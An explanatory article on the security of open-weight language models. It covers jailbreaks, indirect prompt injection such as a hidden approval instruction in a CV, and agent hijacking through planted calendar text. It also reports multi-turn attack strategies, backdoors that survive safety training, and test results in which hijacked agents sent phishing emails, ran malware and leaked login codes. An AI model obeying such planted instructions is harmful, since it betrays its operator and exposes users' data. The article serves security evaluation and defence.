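# Open-weight AI models with known weaknesses: the cybersecurity risks and how to read vulnerability scores

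## What is an open-weight model, and in what sense can it be vulnerable?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude models are not, because Anthropic lets customers use them without publishing the weights. Published tests show how often attackers can make open-weight models misbehave, but the results are easy to misread without some idea of what a model physically is and what it means for one to be weak.

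A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers used in this calculation, and training adjusts them step by step until the predictions improve. They are stored in a file that a person would see only as a very long list of numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and uses about 5.1 billion of them to compute any one token. Its vocabulary holds 201,088 tokens. The file takes up 60.8 GiB, and the model fits on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 GB, which many laptops have.

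Most open-weight models are not "open source", though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of release that runs from fully private models to ones whose developers release weights, training data and code without restriction. Most open-weight models fall between these extremes. Meta, for instance, attaches licence conditions to Llama and publishes the code for running it but not the code for training it. The weights matter most for security because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

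The usual alternative is an API-served model. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers can reach the model only through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Customers send text and get text back. The provider can monitor the traffic, close accounts and quickly replace the model. Someone who self-hosts an open-weight model, which means running a downloaded copy on machines they own or rent, must do these jobs themselves or leave them undone.

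Open-weight models can also be served through an API. Large models need expensive hardware, and many users would rather pay a host by the token than buy it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners for evaluation, then through an API, and finally as full weights. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes the weights of gpt-oss but does not serve the model through its own API, so customers who want a hosted copy have to go to another company, which may or may not add its own filters. A claim that "the model refused" is therefore incomplete without details of who was running the copy and what safeguards they had added.

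### Why people choose open weights

Privacy is the most obvious reason to use an open-weight model. A hospital or law firm that self-hosts a model doesn't have to send its files to anyone, and the model works without an internet connection. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models through a long simulated exercise and compared the costs at the developers' advertised prices. A run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. The savings are less certain for self-hosters, who pay for computing instead of tokens. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial hardware and expertise to serve.

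Users can also adapt an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as uses that a general-purpose developer may neglect. A downloaded model also stays the same unless the user changes it, whereas an API provider can change or retire a model that a customer has spent months testing. This also means that the developer cannot recall a flawed version. Researchers need the weights for work that an API does not allow, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and AISI says this includes some of its own safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights benefit society by spreading power among more organisations and leaving fewer single points of failure.

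### Safeguards and the ways around them

Developers train most released models to refuse some requests. Suppose a model trained not to write insulting verse about private individuals refuses a user's request for a rude limerick about a neighbour. That refusal is a model-level safeguard because training put it into the weights, so every unaltered copy of the model has it.

System-level safeguards are separate from the model's weights. For example, a homework site might run a filter that deletes phone numbers from every answer before a pupil sees it. The filter works regardless of what text the model produces, but it is absent when someone runs the same model without the site. Monitoring, account bans and limits on what a model may do with other software are also system-level safeguards. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that developers will in some contexts have to build extra safeguards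 to match those around its own products. Self-hosters can use gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI that sort text according to a policy the operator writes.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to write a limerick but agrees after the user explains that it is for a grumpy character in the village play, that explanation is a trivial jailbreak.

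In a prompt injection, the attacker need not be the user. They can plant instructions in text that the model will read, hoping to override those of the operator or user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV with a suspiciously good score. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

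Prompt injection can do more damage when the model is an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools that let it act as well as write. For example, an agent might read a calendar and email colleagues to arrange a lunch. Agent hijacking is prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. A calendar invitation might contain planted text that leads the agent to email a greeting to a stranger. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar task in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, along with others in which the agent downloads and runs a malicious program. The technique is the same in each case, but the damage depends on which tools the agent can use.

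### Why a model's weakness is a rate

An ordinary software flaw is usually in a specific place in the code. SQL injection, for example, is an attack on websites that pass a visitor's text to a database. If the programmer has put that text directly into a database command, a visitor can type something that the database will execute as a command. The fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it, and check that attacks of this kind no longer work there. This fix worked wherever people applied it, but that could take years. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that the attacks peaked around 2010.

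A language model has no such line to change. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens and processes every token in the same way. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the stream priority. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions from the system's operator above those from a user, and to put text from tools at the bottom. But a model follows this learned ranking more reliably for some inputs than for others. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has. He considers NIST's comparison of the two attacks dangerous because of what it leads engineers to expect from a fix, but he and NIST both attribute prompt injection to the mixing of instructions and data.

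Jailbreaks have a similar origin. A model learns when to refuse from examples that cover a much narrower range of inputs than the rest of its training. NIST explains that the model can process some inputs well but may not refuse them, because they look unlike anything in its safety training. Blocking a known phrase does little good because an attacker can keep rewording it.

A weakness in a model is a tendency to fail at some rate across many possible inputs. Testers express it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The same model can respond differently to the same text, so results also depend on chance. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks once each against an agent, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 25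 tries would almost certainly succeed. The 80% average therefore suggests that some attacks kept failing while others eventually succeeded.

This is also why it is uninformative to ask only whether a model is vulnerable. In a public competition that CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish them, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model.

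Developers can reduce how often attacks succeed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records falling success rates for prompt injection, though sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But a developer cannot change one weight and show that a whole class of attack no longer works. Further training produces a new set of weights, which has to be tested again.

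### Three routes to harm

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) usefully distinguishes two kinds of harm in *Public Safety*, a 2024 chapter on the risks of publishing model weights. A model can introduce security holes into an application against the deployer's wishes, or the deployer can use the model to cause harm deliberately. NTIA judges the unwanted holes easier to prevent because the deployer wants to prevent them too.

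An attacker can manipulate a model that someone else runs, against the operator's wishes. For example, a company may have an agent that answers customer mail, and an attacker may send it a message containing malicious instructions. The victims are the company, its customers and anyone else whose data the agent can reach. The risk depends on the model's robustness, meaning how often it resists such input, and on the company's system-level safeguards. Models served through an API face this attack too, so it doesn't require open weights.

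An attacker who downloads the weights can run the model as a tool, without having to get past an operator, and use it to write phishing emails or search other people's software for flaws. The victims are third parties who may never have used an AI model. The risk depends mostly on the model's capability, meaning how well it performs the tasks an attacker cares about, and much less on its robustness. AISI notes that trained refusals are often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, and no system-level safeguard exists on the attacker's machine unless the attacker installs one. A model with an excellent robustness score could therefore still help a criminal a great deal. If a model is very easy to manipulate but cannot write working code, it mainly endangers the people who deploy it.

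Jailbreaks blur this distinction somewhat. A person who jailbreaks an API-served model to get help attacking a third party is manipulating someone else's model to use it as a tool. NIST lists this under its own heading, "misuse enablement". Both properties matter here, because the attacker has to get past the safeguards and the model has to be capable enough to be worth the effort.

An attacker can also target the files or servers around the model instead of its behaviour. For example, they might exploit a software flaw to break into the machine that hosts the model, or upload a doctored copy of a popular model for others to download. These attacks harm the organisation that hosts or downloads the model, along with its users. The risk depends on how well the operator has secured the servers and whether the files are genuine, and a robustness test of the original model measures neither. Much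 of this is conventional computer security, where a patch does fix the flaw.

Doctored weights are harder to deal with. NIST cites research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off, survived both later fine-tuning and further safety training. A scan for malicious code may well miss a backdoor in the weights, because weights are numbers rather than code. For API-served models, a different danger is theft of the weights. A thief would have something close to an open-weight model that its developer never chose to release, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

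## How is a model's vulnerability score calculated, and how does it differ from a software severity score?

Testers measure how easily attackers can manipulate a model by attacking it many times and counting how often the attacks succeed. The result depends on decisions the testers make, so two competent teams can publish very different figures for the same model.

Suppose a company wants a model to handle its customer mail. The testers start by listing harmful goals an attacker might have. Getting the model to insult a customer would be mild, and getting it to send one customer's account details to another would be severe. Say they write 45 mild goals and 5 severe ones. If none of the 50 involves deleting files, the final score won't measure whether an attacker could get the model to delete them.

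Next, testers choose the attacks, the techniques they will use to reach each goal. A single-turn attack is one message. A multi-turn attack develops over a conversation, so the attacker can start with something harmless and react to the replies. Testers can take attacks from a fixed list, which puts every model through the same test but lets developers train their models to resist those attacks. They can also use adaptive attacks, which they adjust to each model or defence, as determined attackers do. This makes models harder to compare because each one faces different attacks.

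The testers must also decide how many times to try each attack, since a model can respond differently to the same text. If they use four attacks on each of the 50 goals and try each combination five times, they make 1,000 attempts, 900 with mild goals and 100 with severe ones. In a multi-turn test, one attempt is usually a whole conversation, which may include dozens of messages.

Testers then run the attacks and collect the responses. If they reach the model through a provider's API, the provider's filters may stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone, so the result reflects both the model and its system-level safeguards. Running a downloaded copy without filters tests only the model-level safeguards. Testers also need a rule for requests that time out or come back empty, because counting these as failed attacks makes the model look more robust than leaving them out does.

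Testers then have to judge each response. This is fairly easy when the target is an agent, because they can check whether the account details reached the wrong inbox. Text responses are harder to judge because a model may refuse at first and then give half of what the attacker wanted, or agree and then produce nonsense. Testers can read the responses themselves, search them for telltale phrases or have another language model judge them, and each method produces errors that affect the score.

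### From a success rate to a robustness score

The last step is to combine the verdicts into one number. The usual choice is the attack success rate:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

If 95 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the ASR is 9.5%. Lower is better. Some publishers prefer a robustness score, on which higher is better. The simplest version turns the same result round:

robustness score = 100 × (1 − ASR)

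The model with an ASR of 9.5% therefore has a robustness score of 90.5. Confusing the two scales reverses the meaning of a result, since a model with an ASR of 10% resists nine attacks in ten and a model with a robustness score of 10 resists one in ten. Differences near the top of the robustness scale are also easy to underrate, as a model that scores 98 lets through twice as many attacks as one that scores 99.

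Some testers count goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as reached if any attempt at it worked. If two of the 100 severe attempts succeed and each reaches a different goal, the severe ASR is 2%, but the attackers have reached two of the five severe goals, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but the second rises as testers allow more tries, so it means little unless they also publish the number of tries.

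### How weights change the result

A plain attack success rate (ASR) counts every success equally. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) objects that getting past a bicycle lock shouldn't count the same as getting hold of nuclear launch codes. F5 sells security products for applications, including AI systems, and publishes monthly rankings of models.

In a made-up example, two models each face the 1,000 attempts described above. Model A fails 45 of the mild ones and 50 of the severe ones, for an ASR of 9.5%. Model B fails 90 mild and 2 severe, for an ASR of 9.2%. The gap of 0.3 percentage points is small enough to be chance, but attackers reached severe goals 25 times as often with model A.

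Now suppose the testers count each severe attack as ten mild ones. The 100 severe attacks then carry a weight of 1,000, and the whole test has a weight of 1,900. Model A's failures weigh 45 + (50 × 10) = 545, or 28.7% of the total. Model B's weigh 90 + (2 × 10) = 110, or 5.8%. A's robustness score drops from 90.5 to 71.3, and B's rises from 90.8 to 94.2.

Model B comes out ahead with any sensible weight, but other comparisons are less stable. A third model, C, fails often on mild attacks and seldom on severe ones:

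| Model | Mild failures (of 900) | Severe failures (of 100) | Plain ASR | Severe attacks count 5 times | Severe attacks count 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 9.5% | 21.1% | 28.7% |
| B | 90 | 2 | 9.2% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| C | 300 | 10 | 31.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |

A ranks ahead of C if severe attacks count five times, but behind it if they count ten times. The right weight depends on how much worse the company thinks a data leak is than an insult, so no experiment can settle it. A company whose model has no access to customer data might reasonably ignore the severe column.

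Testers can also introduce weights without stating them. Suppose they calculate one ASR for mild attacks and another for severe attacks, then average the two. Model A gets 5% and 50%, for an average of 27.5%. Although the two rates count equally, each severe attack counts nine times as much as each mild one, because there are nine mild attacks for every severe one. Anyone comparing published averages needs to know whether the testers pooled all the attempts or averaged over categories.

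### What goes into CASI

F5's Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100. F5's *LLM evaluation* (2025) lists three factors in the score. The first is the severity of the impact, so a model should lose more points for disclosing login details than for answering a trivia question. The second is attack complexity, so a model scores worse if simple phrasing defeats it than if only an elaborate attack does. The third is the "defensive breaking point", which F5's leaderboard announcement defines as the easiest path to a successful attack and the least computing power it takes. *LLM evaluation* describes it more loosely, as how quickly and under what conditions the model's defences collapse.

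A successful attack should take more points off a model's score if its consequences are severe, and fewer if the attack was complex. It is much less clear how to score an attack that is both severe and complex, or one that is neither. Any formula has to weight severity against complexity, and different weights could change the order of the models, just as the severity weights did for A and C.

F5 says it publishes its scoring methodologies, but these two accounts list the components of the score without giving their weights, the rule for combining them, the number of attempts per model or the method of judging. Outsiders therefore can't use these accounts to recompute a CASI score or check whether a ranking would hold under different weights. No one can convert the score back into an ASR either, so a CASI score of 70 does not mean that 30% of the attacks succeeded.

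The attacks come from a library that F5 acquired when it bought CalypsoAI, an AI security company. F5 reports adding more than 10,000 prompts to it every month. These additions make it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test, but they could also change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

The leaderboard also shows figures other than CASI, and their names can be confusing. "Performance" is an average over standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so it measures capability rather than resistance to attacks. "Cost of Security" relates what the customer pays to run the model to its CASI score. It does not estimate what an attacker would have to spend.

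### How ARS differs from CASI

F5's Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater resistance, but it is based on adaptive attacks. F5 gives its own AI agents five malicious goals, such as stealing data or manipulating the system. The agents plan their attacks, carry them out over many turns, and revise them after each failure. They target parts of the system that a list of prompts may miss, including hidden instructions and the database from which a model retrieves documents.

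F5 scores the results along three dimensions. "Required sophistication" is how clever an attacker has to be, and "defensive endurance" is how long the system holds out. "Counter-intelligence" is what the attacker learns from failing. For example, a refusal that names the exact rule that triggered it gives the attacker something to work around. An ordinary ASR misses this because it counts the refusal as a complete success for the defence.

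A system can do well on one dimension and poorly on another. One might withstand a thousand simple attacks but fail against a single sophisticated one, while another might resist sophisticated attacks for an hour before one succeeds. F5 doesn't explain in either of its two accounts how it combines such results into one number.

It is also unclear what F5 is scoring. It describes ARS as a measure of a whole AI system, including its retrieval tools and any other agents, but it ranks individual models by ARS. To do that, F5 has to put each model into some kind of test system, which neither account describes. The same model might score differently in a system with fewer tools or stricter filters, so a company can't assume that a published ARS applies to its own set-up. F5 sells the same testing to customers who want their own systems scored. That gives it a commercial reason to argue that simpler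 scores are not enough, but the argument about weights holds regardless.

### CVSS and EPSS

The best-known score for ordinary software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of one flaw from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it.

An analyst calculates a CVSS base score by answering a fixed set of questions. These cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and whether the attack needs special conditions, an account on the system, or a victim who clicks on something. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). In the current version, CVSS 4.0, the analyst rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems that the attacker can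 reach through it. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or above are Critical.

Prompt injection flaws can get a CVSS score when they affect a particular product. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a list of prompt-injection flaws in a public vulnerability database, includes one in GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The flaw has a base score of 6.4 (Medium) under the older CVSS 3.1. The attack works over a network and can seriously damage confidentiality and integrity, but it is complex and does not affect availability.

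That 6.4 gives almost no information about how often the injection works. The closest CVSS metric is attack complexity, which is rated only low or high. The base score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the organisation has anything valuable on the affected system. CVSS has optional metrics for both, but participants at a workshop of the CVE Program, which catalogues software flaws, agreed that many organisations simply use the base score they receive (*CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries*, 2025).

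FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model that FIRST trains on evidence of past exploitation and updates daily. A flaw in an obscure product can have a high CVSS score and a very low EPSS score, because exploiting it would do great damage but nobody is likely to try.

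### Why an ASR is neither

An ASR of 9.5% can look like a probability of the EPSS kind. But EPSS estimates whether attackers will exploit something at all, whereas testers measure an ASR by launching every attack themselves. For a rough estimate of expected harm, one would multiply three things:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

An ASR estimates the second term, but only if real attackers resemble the testers. With the same ASR, model A would have about one successful attack in a year if it faced ten such attacks, and about 950 if it faced 10,000.

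An ASR doesn't measure severity either. A 9.5% ASR can consist entirely of insults or entirely of leaked account details. CASI's weights account for severity, but the score is an average over many attacks, so it doesn't rate a single flaw the way CVSS does.

A high ASR alone is not evidence that attacks are common, because an attack that is easy to carry out may still rarely cause trouble. F5 notes that practitioners rank prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, but says it would not make the top ten of real-world incidents. F5 offers no counts to support this, and organisations may fail to notice or report such incidents.

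### When an AI weakness gets a CVE identifier

EPSS covers only flaws that have a CVE identifier, a unique label in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The identifier lets suppliers, researchers and customers confirm that they mean the same flaw. Several hundred organisations, many of them software suppliers, can assign identifiers.

Assigners follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Assigners may not decide a case solely on the type of technology, so they cannot accept or reject a flaw just because it involves AI.

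One rule is highly relevant to jailbreaks, though it doesn't mention them. Assigners should not normally count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability, though they can if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Trained refusals fit this description well, since everyone expects some attacks to get through. On that reading, an ordinary jailbreak would not qualify. But the rules leave room for judgement, and assigners who can't reach a clear decision should lean towards giving an identifier.

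NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping models out of the catalogue almost entirely. Before assigning an identifier, NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people fix it. Its answer to both is almost always no, because nearly all models are open to jailbreaks and similar attacks. NVIDIA would instead assign the identifier to the application that exposes the model without enough protection, or to the software that loads it. In its example of a loading fault, a program runs malicious code hidden in a model file. The program is at fault, and a patch or a safer file format removes the problem.

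NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, which it blames on the application rather than the database. David C's objection to that comparison applies here too, because an application's programmer may never be able to fix prompt injection completely. The programmer can still limit the damage, for instance by denying the model access to private files, so it makes sense to hold the application responsible for doing that.

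Some models in CAISI's hijacking competition resisted attacks far better than others, so the claim that these problems aren't specific to any one model is also only partly right. The better argument for NVIDIA's position is that a CVE record lists versions of a product as affected or unaffected. GitLab could name the versions that had its flaw and the versions that fixed it. A developer who cuts a model's ASR from 20% to 5% has made real progress but still can't list any version as unaffected.

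Deliberately sabotaged models may be an exception. NVIDIA accepts that an identifier may make sense for weights backdoored through poisoned training data, because the sabotaged weights are a distinct file that people can track and avoid. The CVE Program likewise allows assigners to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

The CVE Program has been trying to agree on more specific guidance. Its AI working group surveyed members about which cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection and unsafe model loading, but no final version appears to have followed. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the group also thought most problems arose in applications rather than in models.

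A model without any CVE identifiers isn't necessarily robust, because the catalogue mostly doesn't record the kind of weakness that an ASR measures. A long list of identifiers doesn't show how dangerous a model is, either. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

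### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to extend CVSS to AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and version 1.0 does not appear to have been released yet.

The idea behind AIVSS is that the same flaw can do more harm in an agent. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor.

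The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates the agent on ten factors. These include whether it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers things between sessions and whether it can change its own code. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The score follows from two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

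AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial protections, and 0.67 for strong protections that the assessor can show are working.

OWASP mentions a flaw that scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. An agent whose factors add up to 6.5 would produce that increase. The difference between 2.1 and 10 is 7.9, and 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 gives an uplift of 4.98. Adding this to the original score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or High. In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring human approval, because most of the risk comes from what the agent can do.

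If an agent has strong protections, the mitigation factor multiplies its score by 0.67, so the highest possible score is 6.7, which is Medium. Even a flaw that CVSS rates as Critical cannot score above Medium in such an agent, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and intends to revise it as organisations report how well their protections work. It is also developing a decision-tree method for use alongside the scores.

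OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It also tells them to treat scores in the same severity band as equal, so a 9.7 does not take priority over a 9.4. An attack success rate (ASR) is a proportion, so it can be averaged as long as the testers state how they weighted the attacks.

AIVSS doesn't replace an ASR, because the formula doesn't include a measured success rate. Suppose two agents have the same flaw and differ only in their models, one of which is vulnerable to 1% of prompt injections and the other to 60%. They get the same AIVSS score unless the assessor counts the first model's resistance as a stronger mitigation, and the mitigation factor has only three settings.

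## What have tests of open-weight and API-served models found?

When testers run the same attacks on open-weight and API-served models, the most resistant model is usually API-served. But API-served models vary widely in resistance, and in one large competition the least resistant model was API-served. Many of the results come from Cisco, Gray Swan and F5, which all sell AI security products and so have a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

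### Cisco's separate tests of the two groups

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single-turn prompts, chosen at random from Cisco's database, without following up on the replies. For the multi-turn test, they wrote 96 malicious goals and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, pursue them in conversations averaging five to ten turns. It used five strategies, including escalating gradually from harmless questions, splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, and asking the tested model to play a character. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks had worked.

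Six months later, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 API-served models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the 15 models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table covers all eight open-weight models and seven of the API-served ones, including those with the lowest and highest ASR in each format.

| Test | Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
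|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Zhipu (Z.ai) GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
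| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Open-weight, Nov 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| API-served, May 2026 | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| API-served, May 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| API-served, May 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| API-served, May 2026 | Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| API-served, May 2026 | xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
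| API-served, May 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| API-served, May 2026 | xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Attacks on all eight open-weight models succeeded more often over a multi-turn conversation than with a single prompt, and the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as 2 to 10 times, but their figures show increases from about 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

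The ranking also changed. Phi-4 tied for first place on single-turn prompts but came fourth in multi-turn conversations, while Gemma rose from fifth to first. Mistral Large 2 was last both times. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if divided evenly, so small differences in the multi-turn column, such as gpt-oss-20b's lead over GLM-4.5-Air, could be chance.

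Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to what each developer prioritised. They note that Meta expects the companies using Llama to add their own safeguards, and that Mistral acknowledges its model has no moderation mechanisms. They credit Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. They inferred this explanation from the developers' documents and did not test it.

Gemma's small size is another possible explanation. The version tested has about one billion parameters, compared with roughly 20 billion for gpt-oss-20b and 70 billion for Llama. An attack succeeds only if the model does what the attacker wants, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation or write something useless. Gemma's single-turn results fit this explanation better than they fit one based on Google's safety training, because its single-turn ASR of 15.3% was above the group's average. Testing a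 larger Gemma would have helped to decide between the two explanations. Chang and colleagues did not do this, though they recommend comparing different sizes of the same model.

### How the format and settings change the ranking

Among the API-served models, Gemini 3 Pro's ASR was four times as high in conversation as on single prompts, and GPT-5.4's was nine times as high, but all three Amazon Nova models had lower ASRs in conversation. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning both had a single-turn ASR of about 34%, so a buyer who saw only those results would have thought them equally resistant. In conversation, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of the 15 models and Grok had the highest. But the two formats use different attack techniques, so the techniques, rather than the extra turns, may explain part of each change.

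An average of the two formats can hide these differences. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe a public Cisco leaderboard that gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight. With that formula, the May figures would give Gemini 3 Pro about 54 out of 100 and Nova Micro about 52, even though Gemini was much weaker in multi-turn conversations and Nova Micro was much weaker against single prompts.

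Turning on reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR from 88.3% to 43.5%. That 45-point drop is larger than the range across the 13 most resistant models in the test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes the non-reasoning version as the default, so customers who don't change the setting get the more vulnerable version. It adds that the researchers found no mention of this kind of effect in the developers' documentation they reviewed.

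Reasoning may help the model notice where a conversation is heading, but Conley and Chang did not investigate the cause. Their result covers only one model, so it does not show that reasoning would protect others to the same degree.

### Why the two Cisco studies cannot be pooled

The average multi-turn ASR was 64.2% for the open-weight models and 27.5% for the API-served ones. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that open-weight models are more than twice as vulnerable. Chang and colleagues counted the conversations in which the attacker had achieved its goal by the end. Conley and Chang counted individual attacks, which averaged 4.8 per conversation. If one attack out of five works, the conversation counts as a complete success by the first method and as a 20% success rate by the second. The method used for the API-served models therefore tends to produce a lower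 ASR for the same behaviour.

The two studies also used different prompts and models of different ages. The open-weight group included Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, while the API-served group included Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. No model appears in both studies, so there is no shared result from which to estimate how much of the gap comes from the method. The 2025 study tested no API-served models, so it cannot show on its own that open-weight models are more vulnerable than API-served ones.

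### CAISI's agent-hijacking tests

CAISI has tested open-weight and API-served models against the same attacks. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details.

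A ratio of 12 could mean rates of 12% and 1%, or of 60% and 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying rates. In one set of tests, the older DeepSeek R1 tried to send the user's two-factor login codes to the attacker 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models.

The four US models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and NIST gives no separate hijacking figure for it, so the test did not compare open-weight models with API-served ones. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were weak, but it is much less informative about open weights. The test also had a political context, since CAISI has a mandate to assess competition between US and foreign AI, and the US commerce secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates".

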